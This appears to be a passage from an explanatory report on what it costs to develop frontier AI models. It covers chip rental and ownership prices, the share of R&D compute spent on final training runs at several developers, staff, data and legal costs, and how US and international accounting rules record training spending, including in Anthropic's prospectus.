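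Better data on price and performance would not remove this problem, because chip performance per dollar improves in bursts. Epoch AI's newer figure for the improvement is 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, slightly faster than the 0.14 in the study. But the improvement was close to zero until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A smooth curve can therefore be well off for any particular run, even if it is about right on average.

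Spreading a chip's price evenly over six years probably understates the cost of a frontier run on new chips. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early in its life, which no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, the ledger's run would cost about $140 million on brand-new chips, nearly as much as renting.

### Idle chips and missing costs

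Owners pay for their chips whether or not they use them. If the ledger's chips were busy 60% of the time instead of 80%, the purchase price would be spread over fewer working hours, and the hourly rate would rise from $1.30 to $1.70. Cottier and colleagues' formula counts only the hours a run used, so the idle hours before and after it are left out of every model's cost. That is reasonable for measuring one run, but the costs of all a developer's runs will add up to less than the developer spent on hardware.

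Idle time in this sense is separate from utilisation. A chip waiting for data during a training run counts as busy here, because no one else can use it.

The $1.30 rate, like the estimates by Cottier and colleagues, leaves out the building, its power and cooling equipment, the people who run it and the interest on the money. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Servers account for about 96 cents of the $1.30. If that were 60% of the full cost, the rate would be about $1.60, so the missing items could explain a large part of the gap between $1.30 and the $2 rent.

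### Which rent to use

Rental prices for the same chip can vary more than fivefold. In July 2026, Spheron, which rents out chips itself, found H100s for $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. At those prices, the ledger's run would cost between $158 million and $885 million.

Much of the variation comes from the type of provider and the length of the contract. Large cloud companies generally charge more than specialist providers. Most of the market runs on contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis, and buyers and sellers negotiate these privately. Providers change their advertised hourly prices only occasionally, so those prices can lag behind the market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

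Rental prices also depend on when the contract was signed. IntuitionLabs reports that short-term H100 prices fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. The price under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI coding tools and other agents, and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive. Some operators delayed buying them. A developer that signed in October was still paying $1.70 in March, so two developers could train identical models in the same month at quite different costs.

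The table prices line A of the ledger, the final run, under several of these assumptions.

| How the developer gets the chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost of line A |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, six-year life, busy 80% of the time | $1.30 | $94 million |
| Owned, six-year life, busy 60% of the time | $1.70 | $122 million |
| Owned, three-year life, busy 80% of the time | $2.49 | $179 million |
| Rented, the ledger's conventional price | $2.00 | $144 million |
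| Rented, one-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $122 million |
| Rented, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $169 million |
| Rented, transaction index, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $197 million |
| Rented, median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $254 million |

Older estimates can rely on outdated rental prices. The AI Index estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is $170 million, or $5.51 for each of the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta reported. That rate was plausible for a cloud customer in 2023 but is far above what Meta would have spent on chips it owned. At the ledger's rates, the same chip-hours cost $62 million rented and $40 million owned. A fair comparison with DeepSeek's run, which was priced at $2 an hour, requires using the same hourly price for both.

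A new company may need capital even if it rents its chips. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers book large clusters for four or five years at a time, and that smaller developers have begun to accept long contracts with more than 20% of the price due in advance. Renting the ledger's 30,000 chips for five years at $2 an hour each would commit a company to $2.6 billion, more than the chips cost to buy, although the rent also covers power and the building. A 20% prepayment would be about $526 million, several times the rental cost of the training run.

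## Experiments, staff and data outside the final run

The final run is usually the easiest part of a model's cost to estimate from outside, but most of the money is spent on other things. In the invented ledger, the final run accounts for 23% of R&D compute spending. The share is about the same or lower at the three real companies with public estimates.

### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

The estimate for OpenAI starts from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, press reports on these documents gave $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was the first year's share of a cost spread evenly over two years, which makes research compute $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. A three-year period would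 make the total $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI's final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million. For the other models it started from the number of operations, often with very wide ranges, such as 10^24 to 10^26 for Sora Turbo, a video model. Together, the final runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

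Because GPT-4.5 makes up most of that sum, the wide ranges for the other models hardly affect the result. If the number of chips, the duration and the price for GPT-4.5 were all at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would still be only about a quarter of R&D compute.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D compute spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They still estimated the final-run costs, by taking each model's operations from Epoch AI's database and converting them to chip-hours and then to dollars. They ran 50,000 simulations, drawing the utilisation and the price per chip-hour at random each time. A run of 10^24 operations costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 a chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.

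In each simulation, Denain and Wu applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, because they expect both to depend mainly on the market and the period. This widens the interval for the total. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled, and the total would have looked more certain than it is.

The last column below roughly converts spending to operations, using the ledger's assumptions of 35% utilisation for final runs and 20% for everything else.

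| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs, share of spending | Final runs, implied cost | Final runs, share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 16% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 34% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 20% |

Denain and Wu warn that a share of spending is not the same as a share of operations, because research generally uses chips less efficiently than final runs do. Dividing OpenAI's final-run operations by 9.6% would therefore overstate its total R&D operations. With the ledger's utilisation figures, the correct multiplier would be about 6 instead of 10.

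### How far the estimates can be trusted

A developer pays for most of a model's computing months before it releases the model. Epoch AI, like Denain and Wu, therefore matches each spending period with models released one quarter later, so OpenAI's spending in 2024 goes with its releases from April 2024 to March 2025. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 but released it in February 2025. If Epoch AI had counted only models released in 2024, it would have excluded GPT-4.5, and the share would have fallen from 9.6% to roughly 2%.

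MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax has not published enough information to estimate the model's compute precisely. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider the median reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and developers tend to spend more on training commercially important models.

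Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls to 12.2%. This understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes experiments on Hailuo. If those experiments took up a third of R&D compute, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%. If Hailuo's training cost $51 million, however, the company's overall share would rise to about 48%. Final runs therefore probably account for less than half of MiniMax's R&D compute, but it could be only slightly less.

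The totals are uncertain, even though they come from listing documents. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu's figure of $141 million is supposed to cover those nine months and the quarter before them. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the second half of 2024. Z.ai's spending may have risen more than fivefold between those two halves, but one of the two sets of figures could also be based on a narrower definition. Z.ai's total also excludes computing on hardware that it owns. If the totals are too low, the true shares for final runs are even smaller.

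These results suggest that older estimates of development cost were too low. Cottier and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failures, while the spending shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply multipliers of about 10, 4 and 8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of developing one model, and a company's R&D compute also includes work on later ones. Their multiplier also applies to operations rather than spending. After the rough conversion in the table, the three companies' multipliers are about 6, 3 and 5, so MiniMax falls within the older range and the other two remain above it.

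### What the rest of the computing buys

No company has published how its R&D compute outside final training runs divides among experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Estimates of this compute come from subtracting the final runs from the total, so they also include any errors in both numbers and any time reserved chips sat idle.

Some of these categories can't be separated even in principle. A researcher who tests a new reinforcement learning method in 2024 may be working on that year's model, the next one or both, and may not know which until the results come in. The developer could separate others, but an outsider couldn't. Where failed runs are counted depends on the method. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from how long its cluster was running, so any restarts in those months count as part of the final run. For models whose cost is estimated from the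 number of operations, the same restarts would be counted in the remainder.

Release decisions also affect how spending is categorized. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, the model's $390 million would have counted toward the remainder instead of final runs, even though the company would have spent the same amount on the same work. Models that a developer trains for particular customers and never releases publicly raise a similar problem. Denain and Wu left these out but expect the effect to be small, because such models are probably light modifications of released ones.

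There is no comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026, although spending has grown a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives a similar figure, with close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

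At this scale, the final run could easily be a small share of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If capacity averaged the equivalent of 1 million H100s over 2025 and half went to R&D, OpenAI had about 4.4 billion H100-hours for developing models. A run as large as Grok 4's, which took 246 million H100-hours, would have used 6% of that. OpenAI may have done larger runs, or several of that size.

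### Staff

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending compares compute with all other costs. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections for 2025, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

| Share of operating expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
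| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39, compared with 49 for the ledger's developer. These ratios overstate the cost of research labour because they cover everyone on the payroll, including salespeople and lawyers. Even so, staff account for only 25% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found for four earlier models. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues used amortised hardware costs, which make the hardware look cheaper and the staff share larger, while MiniMax rents all its R&D compute and Z.ai rents most of it.

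More recent figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its stock market listing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report that operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The compute figure is fairly close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. Everything else came to $5.32 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $2.9 billion. Epoch AI's figure may be lower partly because Epoch AI worked back from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a measure from which companies often exclude share-based pay.

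Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average as $106,920 per employee per month. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports $9.86 billion for compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, and its figures for revenue and operating loss imply total operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Staff therefore made up about 10% of operating expenses and compute 56%. The compute figure includes the cost of serving customers, so neither percentage describes model development alone.

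Staff costs are also growing much more slowly than compute costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, which is 35% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. In the third quarter the ratio was 17%, so applying the first-half ratio to third-quarter compute would have overestimated staff costs by a factor of two.

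### Share-based pay

Share-based pay, which is not cash, made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion staff cost, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The remaining $600 million or so comes to about $38,000 per employee per month, roughly a third of the headline figure.

Share-based pay gives employees shares, or rights to shares, that become theirs over several years if they stay. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values an award on the grant date and spreads that cost over the years the employee must work to earn it. The recorded cost of a researcher's work therefore depends on the company's valuation when it made the award. Sacra reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. An award of 0.001% of the company would have cost $615,000 at the first valuation and $9.65 million at the second. Anthropic presumably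 offers new employees a smaller percentage now, but its accounts can still record very different costs for two people doing the same job.

At least part of share-based pay should count as a cost, because existing shareholders give up part of the company to pay for it and employees would want more cash without it. Employees can also sometimes sell their shares. In February 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic launched an offer that let current and former staff sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares. That is more than the company's total staff cost for the first nine months of the year.

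The best available measure of the shares granted to employees is their value on the grant date, because it is close to what the company and the employee agreed to exchange. Their current value would include gains that neither side could have counted on. But comparisons between developers should list cash pay separately, because otherwise a rise in one company's valuation can look like an increase in its research effort.

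Reported pay packages are a poor guide to either measure. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Such packages usually depend on staying for several years, and if this one did, Meta will have paid only a fraction of it.

Anthropic's rising valuation also increased its reported loss in a way unrelated to staff or to spending on model development. Dina reports that about $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 came from a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later turn into shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same explanation for a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's operations brought in cash.

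### Data

None of these breakdowns lists data separately. The cost of writing training examples is counted under staff if the developer's employees write them, probably under "other" if a contractor's employees do, and under R&D compute if a model does. The same dataset can therefore raise the share of a developer's costs recorded as staff, outside spending or compute, depending on how it was produced.

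Assuming that MiniMax and Z.ai recorded all their payments to outside data suppliers in their "other" lines, MiniMax paid at most $86 million and Z.ai at most $48 million. Both almost certainly paid much less, because those lines also include marketing, offices and professional fees. Anthropic had about $6 billion of third-quarter operating expenses besides compute and staff. Sacra attributes about $2 billion of charges in that quarter to matching employees' donations. The other $4 billion, more than twice the staff cost, could include a lot of spending on data or very little.

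Developers also buy human feedback. At its simplest, people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers also pay specialists such as programmers and doctors to write difficult problems, reference answers and marking schemes for reinforcement learning. The cost of each item depends mainly on how long it takes and who does it. Suppose the ledger's developer bought a million comparisons at $5 each and 20,000 specialist problems at $1,000 each. The comparisons would cost $5 million and the problems $20 million, together adding less than 3% to the full development cost of $914 million. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how a shift from ordinary feedback to specialist work could raise the cost of data even as the number of items fell.

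Developers also license text, images and other material from publishers and online platforms. A licence usually lasts for a fixed period, during which a developer may train several models or none, so the fee is not clearly part of any one model's cost.

Legal settlements are harder to classify. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If Anthropic recorded the whole settlement as an expense in 2025, and the earlier projections left it out, it would account for more than half of the gap between the prospectus and Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's non-compute costs.

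Whether the settlement is part of the cost of training depends on the purpose of the estimate. Anthropic paid it because of how it had acquired books, so it belongs in a history of what the company spent. But it is a poor guide to what another developer would need to spend, since buying the same 500,000 books at an assumed $20 a copy would have cost $10 million. The settlement also covered past conduct and did not give Anthropic a licence for future training. It came years after the company downloaded many of the books, so an estimate of the models' cost made at their release would not have included it.

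### When AI systems do the research

All these categories assume that people do the research and chips do the computing, a division that is breaking down at Anthropic. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the company's listing documents, reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan in those documents as "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors.

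*AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value exceeded the company's monthly staff cost, excluding share-based pay, for the first time. Neely points out that Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so the comparison doesn't show what the usage cost.

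A rough calculation supports that warning. Anthropic's monthly staff cost, excluding shares, was about $200 million in the third quarter and probably a little less in April. Growth of 250 times in eight months, if steady, means doubling every month. At that pace, internal use would have reached roughly $5 billion a month by September, but Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure averaged $3.3 billion a month that quarter. Either most of the growth came before April, or list prices are far above the cost of the computing, or both.

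An analyst could price the same work in at least three ways: at list prices, at the rent of the chips, or at the wages of the people who would otherwise have done it. Rent is the natural choice for consistency with the rest of R&D compute. The argument for list prices is that when chips are scarce, a developer that uses its model internally may have to turn away paying customers, and the lost revenue is a real cost. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter, when, according to Sacra, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. A developer with spare chips, however, loses almost no revenue by using its model internally.

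Replacing staff with AI can lower the cost of developing a model while raising the compute used. Suppose the ledger's developer cuts its $300 million staff spending in half by using AI systems that need 30 million chip-hours, which cost $60 million at $2 each. The full development cost falls by 10%, from $914 million to $824 million, and the staff share falls from 33% to 18%. Spending on R&D compute rises by 10%, from $614 million to $674 million. The final run is unchanged, but its share of R&D compute drops from 23% to 21%.

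This would distort comparisons over time. Some of the growth in R&D compute would come from work previously recorded under salaries, so a series that tracked only compute would overstate the growth in research effort. The cost of research would also start to follow chip rental prices. A 40% rise in rents, like the one SemiAnalysis reported for H100s, would raise the cost of the AI researchers in the ledger from $60 million to $84 million, while the salaries of the remaining human staff would stay the same.

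It would also make R&D compute harder to measure. When Claude writes training code, the compute it uses helps develop a model and so counts as R&D compute. Compute used to draft a sales email for an Anthropic employee neither develops a model nor serves a customer. Both jobs may run on the same chips as customers' requests, and an outsider who sees only a total for inference cannot separate them. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Anthropic derived an inference cost of $2.7 billion from a reported profit margin on sales, which doesn't cover internal use. That omission probably mattered little in 2025, but after growing 250-fold, internal use could now be a large part of the cost.

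So far, Anthropic is not replacing its staff overall with AI systems. 杨 reports that its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its spending on staff is still rising. The AI systems may be doing work that Anthropic would never have hired people to do. If so, their computing adds to the cost of research without reducing the salary bill. The ledger's 10% saving would then become an increase of about 7%, because the developer would pay the extra $60 million without cutting any staff.

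## How company accounts record training costs

Company accounts are better evidence of a developer's total spending than press reports or outside estimates, because an independent auditor checks the annual figures. But accountants sort costs by period and type, and they don't need to calculate the cost of a single model unless the company records that model as an asset. Whether the company is allowed to do so depends on the accounting rules it follows and on how certain the company was that the model would work.

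### The US rules

The main US rule, in ASC 730 of the accounting code, is that companies must expense research and development costs when they incur them. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for the drug industry, gives the example of a company that pays $3 million to use another firm's technology for three years. If the technology has no use beyond the research, the company must expense the whole payment at once.

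O'Reilly's *Research and Development Costs*, a textbook chapter, explains why the rule is so strict. In principle, accountants should match a cost to the revenue it produces, which would mean spreading research spending over later years. But it is hard to link research spending to a particular product, because some of it goes on basic research, some projects fail, and some work has unforeseen benefits. The same problem makes it hard to work out the cost of a single AI model.

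There is an exception for purchased assets that have an alternative future use. According to KPMG, a company can put such an asset on its balance sheet and then charge the depreciation to research as it uses the asset up. AI chips clearly qualify, since they can train another model or serve customers. A developer that owns its chips therefore reports a research expense close to an amortised cost, while one that rents them reports a rental cost. The same test applies to training data. Crowe, an accounting firm, says the treatment depends on what the company intended to do with the data when it acquired it, regardless of whether the model later succeeds.

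A separate rule applies to takeovers. If a company bought the developer in the invented ledger halfway through the final training run, the buyer would record the unfinished model as an asset, even though the developer had recorded no asset for it.

Software has its own accounting rules, which accounting firms generally apply to AI models too. EisnerAmper explains that a company starts capitalising the costs of software it sells to customers once it has established technological feasibility. ASC 350-40 covers internal-use software, which includes programs that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, as they do with most frontier models.

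The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, amended ASC 350-40, its standard on internal-use software, in September 2025. The old version assumed that a project moved through fixed stages. Under the new version, a company starts capitalising costs when management has committed funding and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended, according to 415 Group's *FASB updates the guidance for reporting development costs for internal-use software*. RSM's *FASB Modernizes the Accounting for Internal-Use Software Costs* (2025) says that a company meeting both conditions must capitalise. The change takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, although companies can adopt it earlier, according to CFGI's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software*.

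Frontier models will probably not meet the second condition for most of their development. Under the amendment, companies must consider whether the software has novel or unproven features that they have not yet resolved through coding and testing, and whether they are still revising what it has to do. Both are normal for a frontier model. A developer training a small model by a proven method could meet the condition much sooner, so balance sheets may include routine models but omit the most expensive ones.

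### The international test

Most other large economies use international standards or rules modelled on them. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), usually called IAS 38, separates research from development. Research is planned investigation to gain new scientific or technical knowledge. Development applies such knowledge to a plan or design for a new or much improved product, before commercial production starts. Small experiments fit the definition of research well, while a final training run counts as development because it carries out a plan that the experiments produced.

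Companies must expense all research, and they must capitalise development once they can meet six criteria.

| What the company must show | A frontier model's final run |
|---|---|
| Finishing the asset is technically feasible | Doubtful until late in the run |
| The company intends to finish it and use or sell it | Usually clear |
| The company is able to use or sell it | Usually clear, unless safety tests could block the release |
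| The asset will probably bring economic benefits | Easy with existing customers, harder for a new company |
| The company has the resources to finish | Easy once it has booked the chips |
| The company can measure the spending reliably | Easy for chip-hours, harder for staff who work on several models |

Feasibility is the difficult criterion because, at the start of a run, a developer can be fairly sure of producing a working model of some kind but much less sure that it will be good or safe enough to release. Hugging Face had to restart training SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, and OpenAI reportedly scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing.

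A company can capitalise only what it spends after it decides that it has met the criteria, so the date of that decision matters as much as the decision. IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets* notes that a company can't later reinstate as an asset something it has already expensed. Suppose the ledger's developer met all six criteria on the first day of its final run. It would capitalise the run's $144 million, some salaries, and up to $84 million of synthetic data if it generated the data after that date. The $338 million of experiments would remain an expense. If the developer waited until three-quarters of the way through the run, it would capitalise only $36 million of computing, and if it waited for the final safety tests, it would capitalise almost none. Leaving salaries aside, the recorded cost of the model could range from zero to $228 million, a quarter of the full development cost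 of $914 million.

### Profit in a year of rapid growth

Expensing and capitalising give the same total cost in the end but charge it to different years, which matters a great deal when spending is growing quickly. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, retells an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, when it also spends $1 billion on the next model. The table continues the pattern for another year and leaves out all other costs. A company that capitalises is assumed to charge each model's whole cost to the year in which the model earns its revenue.

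| Year | Revenue | Spent on training | Profit if expensed | Profit if capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million | $0 |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | $100 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $2.2 billion | $11.1 billion | −$8.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

The totals differ by $10 billion, which is the cost of the third model. A company that capitalises training costs still holds that model as an asset at the end of 2025, because the model has not earned anything yet. If the model earns only $3 billion in 2026, the company will have to write off the other $7 billion.

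Amodei argues that each model can pay for itself while the company as a whole reports growing losses. Comparing a model's revenue with its own costs is a fair way to judge whether training it was worthwhile, but it is less reassuring about the company. As Dubach points out, a developer that stopped training would soon face open models with similar abilities at much lower prices. Part of the spending on the next model is therefore needed to keep current customers.

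The gap between the two methods widens as training spending grows faster, and would close once spending levelled off. If every model earns all its revenue in the year after its training, the expensed cost in any year equals the capitalised cost multiplied by the annual growth factor of spending. That factor is 10 in Amodei's example and would be 2.4 at the rate Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs. At that lower rate, spreading each model's cost over two years instead of one would raise the ratio of expensed to capitalised cost from 2.4 to 3.4.

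### What developers do

Anthropic, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all seem to expense most or all of their training costs. The evidence for Anthropic is the size of its compute expense, which was $7.33 billion in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated the company's compute spending that year at $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. If Anthropic had capitalised its training costs, the expense would have been far smaller.

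The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The costs that went to Microsoft roughly match the total computing spending that Epoch AI's figures imply, so OpenAI could have capitalised little of that spending.

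MiniMax and Z.ai are a better test, because companies listed in Hong Kong generally report under international standards or similar local ones. R&D compute made up 45% of MiniMax's operating expenses and 59% of Z.ai's. A capitalised cost would enter operating expenses only gradually, so neither company can have capitalised much of this spending. If either did capitalise some final runs, the totals that Epoch AI took from the listing documents might leave out the cost of those runs. The final runs' share of R&D compute would then be lower than Denain and Wu estimated.

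### Anthropic's compute line

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, contains the company's first public audited annual accounts. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. Auditors have checked the figures for 2023 to 2025 but not those for 2026, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes.

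Anthropic's accounts list its largest expense as "compute and infrastructure". This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.863 billion in the third quarter. The first-quarter revenue and compute figures below are calculated from the half-year totals and the reported growth rates.

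| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (audited) | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% | about −$8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $974 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$567 million |

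The compute line combines the cost of training with the cost of inference for customers. Sacra therefore warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The ratio could fall because customers became less profitable or because Anthropic spent more on training.

An old split between inference and other compute can't be applied to the new total either. Epoch AI estimated 2025 inference costs by assuming a gross margin of 40%, which put inference at 60% of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole compute line. The margin must have risen, but the accounts don't show by how much. At a margin of 60%, inference would have cost $6.5 billion, leaving $2.4 billion for all other compute, including training. At 80%, it would have left $5.7 billion.

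The price of computing also changed during the year. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter went to higher-priced short-term contracts. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, Dina reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). A training run in that quarter would appear to cost more if Anthropic charged it to the short-term contracts than if it charged it to the others. Either choice is defensible, and the total in the accounts would be the same.

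### From cloud services to leased chips

Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that it is increasingly leasing the equipment instead, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Under this approach, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, the leased chips are placed in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it.

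Outside investors pay for much of the hardware. Dina reports that in one $63 billion lease, a new company financed by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy chips from Broadcom and rent them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will absorb losses on the deal.

Strauss and O'Reilly compare the accounting for these leases to how an oil company accounts for a new well, which it treats as an investment whose cost it spreads over time. Under US rules, this treatment applies to finance leases, which cover most of the equipment's useful life or value. A five-year lease on chips that last about six years would probably qualify. When the lease begins, the company records an asset and a debt, each equal to the future payments minus interest. It then depreciates the asset evenly and pays interest on the shrinking debt.

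*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. If that figure and the $161 billion describe the same leases, the difference is about $36 billion of interest, or roughly 9% a year. The example below uses that rate to compare $100 million a year of cloud services with a five-year finance lease that has the same payments.

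| Year | Cloud expense | Lease depreciation | Lease interest | Total lease expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $78 million | $35 million | $113 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $78 million | $29 million | $107 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $78 million | $23 million | $101 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $78 million | $16 million | $94 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $78 million | $8 million | $86 million |
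| Total (rounded) | $500 million | $389 million | $111 million | $500 million |

The developer pays the same cash for the same chips, but under the lease, more of the cost is recorded in the early years. Part of the cost is also recorded as interest, which companies normally report separately from operating expenses. The compute line would therefore fall by 22%, or $22 million a year, and operating profit would rise by the same amount. An analyst who divided the compute line by an estimate of chip-hours would wrongly conclude that computing had become cheaper.

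Treating cloud contracts as finance leases would also change measures based on cash, such as free cash flow. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculates Anthropic's free cash flow for the first half of 2026 as about $3.45 billion, which is $3.93 billion of cash from operations minus $482 million of capital spending. Payments for cloud services reduce cash from operations. Under a finance lease, most of each payment repays debt, which the accounts list under financing, so free cash flow on this definition would be higher even if Anthropic paid the same amount.

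The real change will be more complicated than the example. A chip lease does not cover the building, electricity and maintenance, which a cloud price normally includes, so Anthropic will have to pay for those under other contracts.

### Commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more computing than it has used. According to Global Data Center Hub, its minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier. Over the same period, signed leases that had not yet started grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations.

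Analysts have added these up in different ways. Forlini's total is $542 billion to $567 billion, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz gets roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the filing's measures can't simply be added because they overlap, and that Anthropic left its overall figure blank, to be filled in by a later amendment.

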